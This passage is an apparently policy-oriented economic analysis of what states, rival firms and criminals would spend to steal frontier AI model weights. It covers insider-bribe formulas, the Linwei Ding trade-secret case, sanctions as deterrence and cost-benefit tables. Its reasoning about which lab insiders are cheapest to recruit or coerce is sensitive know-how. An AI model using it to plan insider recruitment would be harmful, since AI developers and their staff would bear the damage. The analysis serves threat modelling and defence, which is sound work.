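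Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state's hacking unit costs $100 million a year to keep and runs 50 operations a year. Each operation costs another $1 million for travel, equipment and purchased tools. The unit is considering a target worth $20 million to the state, with a 10% chance of success. Ignoring penalties, the expected gain before costs is $2 million. The table gives three ways to count the cost.

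| Method | Cost of the operation | Value the target needs to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost | $1 million | $10 million |
| Full cost, shared among 50 operations | $3 million | $30 million |
| Building the unit for this one operation | $101 million | $1.01 billion |

The state has already committed the $100 million for its unit, so that money shouldn't affect whether it runs the operation. By marginal cost, the operation is worth doing, and the state could spend up to $2 million on it. Charging the operation $2 million for its share of the unit would wrongly suggest that nothing is left to spend on the operation itself. A newcomer without a unit would need a target about 100 times as valuable as the established state does.

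The full cost matters when the state decides whether to create or keep the unit. The 50 operations must then produce a combined expected gain of at least $150 million a year.

Marginal cost can also be higher than it looks if the unit is already fully occupied. If attacking the new target means dropping another operation that would have gained the state $1.5 million after its own costs, the new operation costs $2.5 million rather than $1 million, and the state should not attack. RAND's point applies best to tools that the attacker can reuse without wearing them out, and less well to its best specialists, who can only work on a few targets at once. The top-priority operations that would fall in OC5 need many such specialists.

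A customer without a hacking unit can buy one operation at a time from a contractor, which pays for the staff and tools and tries to recover the cost from all its customers. A police department that paid i-Soon $15,000 didn't need to spend $100 million on a unit of its own, and a rival firm might be able to hire hackers the same way.

### The operations missing from the record

The public record leaves out most operations, including nearly all undetected failures. Counting only the successes makes spying look cheaper than it is. If a state makes 20 attempts at $5 million each and two succeed, it spends $50 million per success. An analyst who knows about only those two would put the figure at $5 million.

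Successful operations that nobody discovered are also missing, and they may have been cheaper than the famous ones. An operation that needs 1,000 engineers and breaks into more than 100 organisations gives many people a chance to notice it. Crypto AG was bought for less than 3% of what the CIA spent on the submarine, and its use for spying stayed secret for decades afterwards. People began publicly asking what Azorian cost only because newspapers exposed the project in early 1975, while the CIA was preparing a second attempt, which President Ford then cancelled.

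The two gaps distort the record in opposite directions, and nobody outside the agencies knows which is larger. The i-Soon documents have less of this problem because they include routine jobs that would never have made the news. But they cover only one contractor, and its customers may have given their hardest targets to someone else.

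## The price of an insider and the pay of AI lab staff

Someone who already has access can save an attacker most of the work of a break-in. RAND places insiders in OC3, the tier with a budget of up to $1 million. That sum may not tempt many staff at frontier AI companies, because they earn so much. But a bribe only has to cover what a person risks by taking it, and many people with access risk far less than someone on average pay would.

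### What lab staff earn

OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*. Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* (2026), relaying the Guardian, uses the accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary to calculate an average of about £791,000 in salary and £1.5 million in shares for each of its 110 staff.

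Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on its staff in its latest reported quarter. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) divides this by about 5,300 employees to get $322,000 each for the quarter, or roughly $1.3 million a year. That figure overstates take-home pay because it includes benefits and payroll taxes, but it leaves out restricted stock units, which are shares that employees receive if they stay long enough. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026) explains that Anthropic would count these as an expense only once it listed on the stock market, and that $23.7 billion of that expense was still to come.

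Anthropic listed in November 2026. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026) values the company's outstanding options and stock units at $232.5 billion, or almost $44 million per employee, at $83 a share. Most employees probably have much less, because Anthropic had only about 940 staff at the end of 2024 and those who joined early got their options when the shares were cheap.

The largest pay offers have gone to a few people. In the summer of 2025 Meta offered top executives and researchers at rival companies packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and, in rare cases, $1 billion.

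An employee who gets caught doesn't lose all this wealth. Vested shares, which the employee has already earned, normally stay with the employee after a dismissal, though a court may order payments out of them. Unvested shares normally go back to the company. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports that about half the value of Anthropic's options had vested by the end of June. If the same was true at the listing, and none of the stock units had vested, the unvested awards were worth about $155 billion, or $29 million per employee.

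### The least a person should accept

A person who cares only about money should accept a bribe if it is larger than the expected loss:

least bribe = q × (E + F)

Here q is the chance of being caught, E is the earnings the person would lose, and F is the amount the person would pay to avoid the punishment. With a 20% chance of being caught, $10 million of earnings at stake and a punishment valued at $10 million, the minimum bribe is $4 million. If the authorities would also seize the bribe, the minimum rises to $5 million, because the insider has only an 80% chance of keeping the money.

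The table applies the formula to different people. The $29 million is the Anthropic average above, and the other inputs are invented.

| Person | Earnings lost | Punishment valued at | Chance of being caught, as the person sees it | Least bribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher in the example | $10 million | $10 million | 20% | $4 million |
| Employee with average unvested stock | $29 million | $10 million | 20% | $7.8 million |
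| The same employee, feeling safe | $29 million | $10 million | 2% | $780,000 |
| Researcher about to leave anyway | $0 | $10 million | 20% | $2 million |
| Researcher about to leave, feeling safe | $0 | $10 million | 2% | $200,000 |
| Office cleaner | $40,000 | $200,000 | 2% | $4,800 |

High pay does raise the price of bribing an insider. A $4 million bribe is four times the OC3 budget, so most criminal gangs could not afford the researcher in the example. But it is less than half of an OC4 budget, and small compared with what a rival firm might gain. In the earlier example, a copy of a model stolen on release day was worth $200 million to a rival. If an insider had a 50% chance of delivering it, the firm could pay up to $100 million, minus its own expected penalty. An insider with a 20% chance of being caught would need to have $500 million at stake to refuse that much, and only people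 with the largest pay packages have that much to lose.

Raising pay is also an expensive way to deter bribery. Giving each of 5,300 employees another $10 million in unvested stock would cost $53 billion. At a 20% chance of being caught, it would raise the smallest bribe an employee would accept by $2 million. For the researcher in the example, raising the chance of being caught from 20% to 30% would have the same effect.

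### What spies and insiders have been offered

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, asked the Soviets for $50,000 when he first approached them in 1985, and received about $2.5 million over the next nine years. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, asked the KGB for $100,000 the same year, and received about $1.4 million in cash and diamonds over two decades of intermittent spying. Both men were sentenced to life in prison.

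If each man had valued a life sentence at $10 million, Ames's first request would have made sense only if he thought his chance of being caught was 0.5% or less, and Hanssen's only at 1% or less. Their total payments would have justified a 25% chance of being caught for Ames and 14% for Hanssen. The totals fit the formula fairly well, but neither man could be sure at the start that he would get the later payments. Both earned government salaries, and the $2.5 million Ames received is less than two years of the average OpenAI stock award.

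Other people have refused offers larger than the formula's minimum. In 2020 a Russian man, Egor Kriuchkov, offered an employee at Tesla's Nevada factory $1 million to put malicious software on the company's network. At a 20% chance of being caught, that would have offset the risk of losing $5 million, probably more than the employee had at stake. The employee told Tesla, and the FBI arrested Kriuchkov.

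Criminal gangs now make such offers openly. In 2021 the ransomware gang LockBit promised millions of dollars to insiders who would let it into their companies' networks. In 2025 someone claiming to represent another gang, Medusa, offered a BBC reporter 15% of any ransom for access to his work computer, and then raised the offer to 25%. He refused. Such a share pays out only if the gang collects the ransom. If the gang had a 10% chance of collecting $10 million, a 25% share would be worth $250,000 on average. Offers become public mostly when somebody refuses them, so public offers show what attackers will bid but not what insiders accept.

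### The case of Linwei Ding

The best-documented insider theft at a leading AI company involved a job offer and no known bribe. Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019, and he worked on the software that lets thousands of chips train a model together. According to The Wire China, he started talking to a recruiter in China in 2020. The recruiter put him in touch with six companies, with little success, and in the spring of 2022 introduced him to Yuan Ye, chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu.

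Ding began uploading confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022. From about 13 June he received emails indicating that Rongshu had offered to make him its chief technology officer, at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month, or about $178,000 a year, plus an annual bonus and stock, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). In its original case, the department alleged that investors were told Ding owned 20% of the company, so he may have expected to make most of his money from the shares.

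Rongshu can't simply have bought the files, because Ding started copying them before it made the written offer. Prosecutors presented no evidence that he sent the files to anyone. However, when Yuan asked him that August to brief Rongshu's staff on Google's internal library, Ding replied that documents were confidential but "knowledge is not, after one [leaves] the job".

He left Rongshu in April 2023 and founded his own company, Zhisuan, while still working for Google. Zhisuan was accepted by MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme whose standard deal was $300,000 for a 7% stake. Those terms would value the company at $4.3 million and any stake Ding held at no more than $4 million on paper. Prosecutors say he signed such an agreement, though MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026).

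Google came close to missing the theft. In December 2023 it noticed some new uploads, and an investigator closed the matter after Ding signed a statement that he had deleted the files. The investigator didn't know about the more than 1,000 files Ding had copied earlier. Later that month someone outside Google told the company that Ding had pitched his start-up in Beijing. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to China on a one-way ticket.

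In January 2026 a jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The maximum sentences were 15 years for each espionage count and 10 for each theft count, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*.

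Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a fine. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* puts the fine at $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives $2,500. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related companies.

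The formula helps explain how a modest job offer could accompany such a serious theft. Ding wanted to leave Google anyway, so losing his job there would have mattered little to him. He probably thought he was unlikely to be caught, since he had copied files for almost a year without anyone stopping him. If he had flown out a day earlier, he might have been beyond the reach of an American court. His lawyers said he had lost his career in technology, Zhisuan was defunct and he might have to leave the United States. Those losses were probably much larger than the fine and restitution.

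Anthony Levandowski, a more senior engineer who left Google's self-driving car programme and later worked for Uber, did not face a much heavier punishment. He pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft. A judge gave him 18 months in prison, a $95,000 fine and $756,499 in restitution, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. An insider who looked at these two cases might put F well below $10 million.

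The files may also have been worth less to a buyer than their number suggests. An expert witness for Ding thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system, or parts of it, from the 105 documents that prosecutors called trade secrets. The jury still found that Ding had stolen trade secrets, but it didn't have to decide what a competitor could have built with them.

### Why people sell for less

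Some people want to help the buyer, or to hurt their employer. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union mainly out of political conviction. Others feel that their employer has overlooked them. The formula can include these motives as a value, X, that the person places on the act itself:

least bribe = q × (E + F) − X

If the researcher in the example would give up $4 million to help a cause or take revenge on a manager, the attacker doesn't have to pay. Coercion works the same way, with X as the harm the person expects from refusing. A threat against relatives in another country may cost a government very little, and high pay doesn't protect an employee against it.

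Insiders can also misjudge their risk of being caught. In the table, an employee who thinks the risk is 2% will accept a tenth of the bribe they would want at 20%, even if the true risk is 20%.

Attackers can look for people who would sell secrets for relatively little money. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that three large data breaches, which exposed security clearance files, health records and credit histories, could show a foreign government who holds a clearance and who is in debt. Even someone with valuable shares may need cash. OpenAI's London staff get two-thirds of their pay in stock that they can't freely sell, and Anthropic's staff could sell only a small part of their stock when the company listed.

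Support staff may be cheaper to bribe than researchers. In April 2025, Dean suggested as an illustration that an attacker might get important training secrets with a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner. No such payment is known to have been made. The figure is close to the $4,800 in the table, but only because that cleaner has little to lose and expects to get away with it. A cleaner could photograph a whiteboard or leave a recorder in a meeting room, but getting the weights would take someone with much deeper access.

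### How many insiders there may already be

Dean assumes that other countries have already compromised about 0.5% of the staff with privileged access at the leading American AI company, rising to 1% in 2026. Staff have privileged access if they are allowed to see more than a tenth of the most useful 20 kilobytes of secrets from the past month, and they are compromised if they are actively leaking to another country, as spies or under coercion. Dean puts the number with privileged access at about 1,000 in 2024 and 2,000 in 2026, so his rates imply about five compromised people in 2024 and 20 in 2026.

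He bases the 0.5% on the Manhattan Project, which he says had a roughly similar rate of spies among its 1,000 most important employees. The true rate may have been higher, because this counts only the spies that historians know about. But the Soviet Union was an American ally for most of the project, and many scientists sympathised with it, so a Chinese or Russian intelligence service today might find fewer willing helpers, though it could offer more money.

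Halving the number of people with access lowers the chance of having a spy among them by less than half. If each person independently had a 1% chance of being compromised, a group of 200 would have an 87% chance of including at least one spy, and a group of 100 would have a 63% chance. With a 0.5% chance per person, those figures would be 63% and 39%. In Dean's scenario, the group shrinks to about 200 people during 2027 and still includes one spy until August.

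An attacker that already has a source inside a company doesn't have to pay to recruit one, so the extra cost of another theft may be close to zero.

### Hiring instead of bribing

A rival firm can often get the knowledge it wants by hiring an insider. In 2025, Meta hired more than 20 people from OpenAI, including Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT. Dean thinks around 1,000 employees at the leading company could probably reproduce its training secrets from memory, so a new hire may bring a lot of valuable knowledge without taking any files.

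A $100 million pay package is 25 times the $4 million bribe in the example, but it also pays for years of the researcher's work. If the employer would have paid $70 million for an equally good researcher with no inside knowledge, it is paying only $30 million for the knowledge. It also faces no criminal penalty, though the old employer may sue. Outsiders can't tell how a real offer divides between work and knowledge, so Meta's offers are poor evidence of what the secrets alone are worth.

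Governments can recruit openly too. Ding applied to a talent programme in Shanghai. According to the indictment, such programmes offer salaries, research funds and laboratory space to people who bring knowledge to China. Prosecutors told the jury that Ding broke the law by taking Google's trade secrets, not by leaving to start a company in China.

An employee hired from another lab can't memorise its models' weights, and their knowledge of its methods goes out of date. A source who stays at the lab can keep reporting on its latest methods. A rival firm that can afford to hire lab staff has little reason to risk bribing them unless it wants the weights or continuing access. A state has more reason to offer bribes, because some of the people it wants would never agree to move.

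## Risks that deter attackers apart from money

An insider who sells secrets risks a career and a prison term, but the organisation behind the theft has other things to lose. In the break-even rule, L is the size of those losses and q is the chance of suffering them. A single q is a simplification, because being caught happens in stages. A developer may find a break-in without learning who did it, and a government that knows who did it may decide to do nothing. It is more accurate to price each stage and add them up:

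expected penalty = q₁ × L₁ + q₂ × L₂ + q₃ × L₃

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state faces a 50% risk that the developer finds the intrusion, which would cost the state $10 million in tools and access. It also faces a 20% risk of public blame, which would do $15 million of diplomatic damage, and a 5% risk of sanctions, which would cost its economy $200 million. The expected penalty is $5 million + $3 million + $10 million, or $18 million. Sanctions are the least likely consequence but account for more than half of the total, so the estimate would fall to $10 million if their risk were 1% and rise to $28 million if it were 10%.

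The people who order the theft may not count all of these losses. An intelligence service loses its own tools, but exporters and diplomats bear most of the other losses. A service that considered only its own losses would put the penalty at $5 million.

### What each attacker stands to lose

| Attacker | Main costs of being caught | What reduces them |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Prison, seized money and equipment | Living where foreign police can't reach them |
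| Rival firms | Damages, sanctions, lost customers and suppliers | New subsidiaries, court challenges, a large home market |
| States | Retaliation, expelled officers, lost tools and access | Denial, and threats of countermeasures |

Prison is a serious deterrent only if arrest is likely. Just Security notes that American charges against people in China would be hard to enforce, and the same is true of charges against gangs in any country that won't hand over its citizens. Such a gang mainly risks its money, equipment and freedom to travel.

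A rival firm has more to lose because it needs customers, banks and suppliers. The American penalty mentioned most often is the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. The department needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that a firm threatens national security or foreign policy, a much lower standard than a criminal court's, so q is higher for a listing than for a conviction. A firm may not have to do anything wrong to be listed. In November 2026 the department listed Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary and six other companies, citing a risk that they would divert advanced chips. It did not identify a specific violation by the subsidiary, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*.

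Being listed harms companies less than it might seem. Just Security cites evidence that some Chinese companies have set up unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of being listed. Z.ai, then usually called Zhipu, was listed in January 2025 and has since released open-weight models that trail the best closed models at hacking by only several months. Firms can also fight other kinds of designation in court. Alibaba challenged its place on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies, and in October a judge blocked some of the resulting restrictions.

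For a state, exposure can ruin tools that took years to develop. If a break-in relied on an unknown flaw in common software, the maker will fix the flaw once someone finds it, and the state can no longer use it against other targets. The AI developer will also improve its security. Banerjee suggests that an attacker might therefore have only "one chance" to steal weights, though he wouldn't be surprised if it had many, because security is hard. Suppose a state expects to try for three more models, each worth $200 million to it. If discovery cuts its chance of success from 20% to 5% each time, those attempts lose $90 million in expected value (15% of $600 million), not counting any reaction from other governments.

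### Why secret use is safer

A stolen model is hard to use openly because its developer may recognise it. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to publish stolen weights, since its diplomatic relations would suffer if the world knew it had stolen from an American company. Activists who believe models should be free might publish them anyway. Publishing anonymously would reveal the theft but not necessarily who was responsible. A company that charges for access would find it harder to stay anonymous, because its customers need a way to find it.

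How the thief uses the model therefore changes both V and q. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a firm has already stolen a model. Selling access would earn it $100 million with an 80% risk of being identified, and using the model only for its own research would be worth $60 million with a 10% risk. If being identified would cost the firm $100 million, research is worth $50 million on average and selling is worth $20 million. Selling is better only if being identified would cost less than about $57 million. An analyst who combines the profits of open sale with the risks of secret use will overestimate the attack budget.

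### The agreement of 2015

The closest thing to a test of deterrence against a state is the agreement that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced on 25 September 2015. The Obama administration (2015) said that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. Rennack and Theohary's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* also lists promises to answer requests for help in dealing with malicious activity, promote norms of behaviour and hold a high-level dialogue. Observer Research Foundation's *The US-China Cyber Agreement* also mentions a hotline, and reports that China soon made a similar agreement with Britain.

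The pledge left both governments free to spy for national security. CNAS's *Crackdown* (2015) pointed out that the United States distinguished this from commercial spying much more clearly than China did. Xi had also denied that China had ever supported commercial theft, so it was unclear what he had agreed to stop. Stealing a frontier model would count as both kinds of spying, because an army and a company could use the same file.

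The best-known measurement came from the American security company FireEye in June 2016. It examined 262 break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests, and found that the number of break-ins had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and thirteen groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the pledge. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported attempted break-ins at American technology and drug companies starting the day after the pledge was announced.

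The threat of punishment is one explanation for the fall. The United States charged five Chinese army officers with commercial hacking in May 2014, about when the decline started, and by August 2015 newspapers were reporting that it planned sanctions on Chinese companies. Xi was also reorganising the army and campaigning against corruption, which would have discouraged officers from hacking for private customers regardless of US threats. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, so if the work moved to more skilled groups that were better at hiding, thefts fell by less than 90%.

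The timing suggests that the pledge did little to start the decline in attacks, though it may have helped to prolong it. In 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China was breaking the agreement but that attacks had dropped dramatically after it. By then the United States and China were in a trade war, and China had less to gain from complying. A specific threat may deter a state for a few years, and the state may resume its attacks when the threat weakens.

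### Threats and talks in 2026

US threats over AI in 2026 have mostly concerned distillation, but they are the best available guide to how the US government would respond if model weights were stolen. In April a House committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which CNAS says would direct the government to identify and punish those responsible. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for industrial-scale campaigns that amounted to theft, according to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

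By mid-October the government had listed no company over distillation (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). A month later Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass the act and the government to list the accused developers. American agencies had publicly named six companies in September, so the missing part of q was the chance that they would be punished.

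China's ability to retaliate helps explain the delay. In June an interagency panel approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). Four days after Bessent's post, China's commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" to protect its interests (China Daily, 2026, *US warned over AI sanctions threat*). Its strongest measure would be restricting critical mineral exports. Just Security notes that the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that new controls on rare earths would wreck the trade truce, which runs to 10 January 2027.

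A US rule announced on 16 November requires American suppliers to get permission before selling advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The limit is equivalent to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 months if it loses all its overseas computing (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)). Z.ai's next flagship model, due in November, could be delayed into 2027 (VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026)).

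These penalties deter theft only if a firm can avoid them by not stealing. The rule applies to Moonshot whatever it does, so the delay belongs in L only if a theft would make it more likely or longer. A firm that has already lost its chips and American customers has less left to lose, so Just Security proposes imposing penalties in steps, first the Entity List, then a ban on renting American computing, and finally an asset freeze, with clear conditions for lifting each one.

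The two governments also held their first dialogue on AI in September, under their trade negotiations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)), and Trump and Xi then agreed to set up a safety channel (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the aims are to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing models, keep humans in control and report serious incidents. The aims do not include preventing theft. American officials did raise distillation at separate talks in Chengdu in July, where Chinese officials said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments.

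There are small signs that the threats have had some effect. Khaleej Times reports that Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins, which they would have little reason to do if they expected no consequences.

### How little states have paid

States have often faced little punishment for espionage. In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers had taken the records of more than 21 million people from its personnel office. Officials blamed China in private and in the press, but the government imposed no sanctions for the theft. The American response to the SolarWinds operation was also modest for an operation of that size. Washington expelled ten Russian diplomats and sanctioned several Russian technology companies, partly for other Russian actions.

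The Nvidia affair of 2026 is harder to interpret. In October The New York Times reported that American officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, was a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). China rejects the allegation. Three weeks later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Bessent said they didn't discuss it (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). But Rush Doshi, a former White House official, said the controversy had driven the new rule on remote computing. If he is right, the affair did almost no diplomatic damage but did serious harm to Chinese AI developers. They would probably have suffered some of that harm anyway, since the House had passed a bill on remote access in January.

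Governments tend to treat spying on one another as normal, but they have reacted more strongly to theft meant to benefit companies, as when the United States charged five Chinese military officers in 2014 with hacking American firms. A state that stole model weights could not be sure which response it would get.

### Putting a number on the risk

The most direct way to price a consequence is to find out what the attacker, or someone like it, has paid to avoid something similar. SK Innovation's settlement, for example, suggests that losing the American market would have cost it at least $1.8 billion. The figure would be much smaller for a rival with no American sales. For Moonshot, an analyst could estimate the profit lost during the extra six months between releases. If it lost a hypothetical $10 million a month, the delay would cost $60 million.

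The gains a state gives up to avoid punishment can be used to estimate how much it values avoiding it. Suppose that after 2014 China ran 40 fewer commercial espionage operations each year, each of which would have gained it $3 million after costs. If it did so to avoid American punishment, it valued avoiding that punishment at $120 million a year or more. If army reform caused half the decline, the figure falls to $60 million. Nobody outside the Chinese government knows the real inputs, and the estimate depends on correctly explaining the decline.

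When no such evidence exists, it is better to leave L open and work out where the decision changes:

largest loss the attacker can accept = (p × V − C) ÷ q

In the first example of a rival firm, the weights were worth $100 million and the operation had a 20% chance of success. If the operation costs $10 million, the firm expects to gain $10 million before counting any penalties.

| Chance of being punished | The theft pays only if the loss is below |
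|---|---|
| 5% | $200 million |
| 10% | $100 million |
| 30% | $33 million |
| 60% | $17 million |

A firm that risks a loss like Moonshot's $60 million should not attack if the chance of punishment is above 17%. If it risks a loss like SK's $1.8 billion, that threshold falls to about 0.6%.

An analyst can also use the threshold to decide when to stop refining the estimate. If experts put the attacker's loss between $40 million and $300 million and the chance of punishment at 30%, the theft doesn't pay anywhere in that range, so the analyst doesn't need to work out which expert is right. If the chance is 10%, the theft pays only if the loss is below $100 million. The analyst should then report that figure and explain what would push the loss above it.

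## Estimates of what states would spend to steal frontier weights

We can't infer how much a state would spend on a theft from the largest loss it could accept. The most quoted figure, $1 billion, comes from RAND's top tier of attackers and describes what a leading state could spend. Few publications try to estimate what a state would spend, and most of those give no figure.

### What kind of claim each one is

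Sella Nevo led RAND's 2024 study of model weights. In an interview about it, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, he said that a thief avoids at least hundreds of millions of dollars in costs and might gain "years of advantage". Andrew Lohn, who studies AI and hacking at Georgetown University, was more cautious, telling a US congressional commission in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026) that China's incentives to steal American AI were "mixed".

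| Source | Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | A top-priority operation can have a budget of up to $1 billion | What the strongest states are able to do |
| Banerjee | Some states might pay more than $100 million for weights | Guess at a purchase price |
| Dean | China steals the leading American model in early 2027 | Forecast within a scenario, with no price |
| Nevo | Theft saves hundreds of millions of dollars and perhaps years | Value to the thief |
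| Lohn | China has reasons both to steal and not to bother | Judgement about motive |

RAND's $1 billion figure is an upper limit. The full definition of its tier, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint, includes the few operations that the most capable states care about most, and RAND says even those states run them infrequently. The figure belongs to one of the two strongest tiers of attacker, and the experts RAND interviewed disagreed more about what those two tiers could do than about the weaker three.

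Much of the money may also be wages that the state would pay anyway. At an assumed $200,000 each per year, the tier's 1,000 people would cost $600 million over three years. A state that already employed them could run the operation with the remaining $400 million in new money, though it would have to take them off other important targets.

Banerjee's $100 million is what a state might pay for weights someone else has already stolen. A buyer that pays on delivery doesn't bear the risk of failure, but a state that runs its own operation does. If that state values the weights at $100 million and has a 20% chance of success, it should spend no more than $20 million on the operation. Banerjee also doubts that stolen weights have much financial value.

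Dean's forecast is about whether a theft will happen, but his scenario also suggests what an attacker might spend. The American company's defences can stop an OC3 attacker when China steals the model, and the company strengthens them against OC4 only afterwards. An OC4 operation, with a budget of up to $10 million, might therefore have been enough.

Dean supports the forecast with an anonymous poll at AI security workshops, which asked whether a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. He reports a strong consensus and reads it as a sign that current security is far from adequate. Security professionals are well placed to judge how weak the defences are, but they know much less about foreign governments' priorities, and the question didn't ask what a theft would cost.

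### What would justify a billion dollars

In the model of an attack in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), the chance of success depends on what both the attacker and the defender spend, so an attacker should add money only while each extra dollar raises the expected gain by more than a dollar. For a state choosing between a $10 million operation and a $1 billion one, ignoring penalties, the test is:

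least value that justifies the larger operation = $990 million ÷ increase in the chance of success

| Chance with $10 million | Chance with $1 billion | Value the weights must have |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | $1.3 billion |
| 5% | 50% | $2.2 billion |
| 20% | 50% | $3.3 billion |
| 40% | 60% | $5 billion |

The chances are invented, except for the 5%, which comes from Dean's definition of a defence that holds against the matching tier. The weaker the defences are against a cheap attack, the less a state gains from an expensive one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, but it doesn't estimate how much such an attacker would need to spend.

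All four values are well above the earlier estimates for a single stolen copy, which were $200 million for a four-month lead and at most $800 million for the cost of rebuilding Grok 4. To justify spending the $1 billion, a state expecting a six-month lead would have to value each month at between $220 million and $830 million.

The state could also try several cheaper operations. If each attempt costs $10 million and has an independent 5% chance of success, ten attempts cost $100 million and have a 40% chance of at least one success. Making all ten is worthwhile if the weights are worth more than $250 million. In practice, a defence that stops one attempt will often stop the next, and every attempt adds to the risk of exposure. Attempts on different companies are closer to independent, and several companies have models of similar ability.

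### Why a state might pay a great deal

Nevo's claim of "years of advantage" is the strongest on this side, and *AI Security Priorities* makes a similar one. Neither explains how it arrived at years. Lohn estimates that Chinese models are about six months behind the leading American ones, so a copy of the best released model would save China about that much time, unless the model also sped up later work. A stolen model could save years for a country much further behind, but such a country would probably find a free Chinese model nearly as useful.

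Lohn says China had little motive to steal AI until recently, but that the best models now give a tactical advantage in hacking. Anthropic was keeping its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, and Lohn pointed out that China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. A government might pay for that knowledge even if it never used the model, because it would learn which of its own systems were at risk.

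Lohn says the companies also have a backlog of thousands of newly discovered software flaws that nobody has fixed yet, which an intelligence service would want. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 2,000 and that 1% of them are each worth the $500,000 that RAND gives for a way into the Chrome browser. Those 20 flaws would be worth $10 million, which is a whole OC4 budget. A state that broke in for the weights might recover its costs from the flaws alone, provided it used them before the software makers fixed them.

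Military use could make stolen weights more valuable. Just Security argues that the US government has an interest in keeping copied capabilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems, regardless of what the developers lose. But a military would gain only the stolen model's improvement over the free models it already uses.

Mahmood (2026), who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, told a House committee that China wants to overtake the United States by 2030. He argued that China's weaknesses in capital, talent and chips increasingly force it to compete by illegitimate means. His institute was asking Congress for countermeasures, so it had a reason to stress the threat. A shortage of talent is also a stronger reason to steal weights or recipes than a shortage of chips, which smuggled chips would address more directly.

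### What faster AI research would be worth

A stolen model can be worth far more than its lead if it helps the thief's researchers build the next one. Suppose a state obtains a model six months before it would have had an equal one, and the model makes its AI research s times as fast. In those six months its researchers do 6 × s months of work at the old pace, so they gain:

months gained = 6 × (s − 1)

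| Speed-up | Months gained | Value at $50 million a month | Value at $200 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.6 | $30 million | $120 million |
| 1.2 times | 1.2 | $60 million | $240 million |
| 2 times | 6 | $300 million | $1.2 billion |
| 5 times | 24 | $1.2 billion | $4.8 billion |

These sums are in addition to the value of the model's other uses. If each month is worth $50 million, the earlier figure for a rival firm, only the fivefold speed-up from Banerjee's example would come close to justifying a billion-dollar operation. A state that valued each month at $200 million could reach that level with a twofold speed-up.

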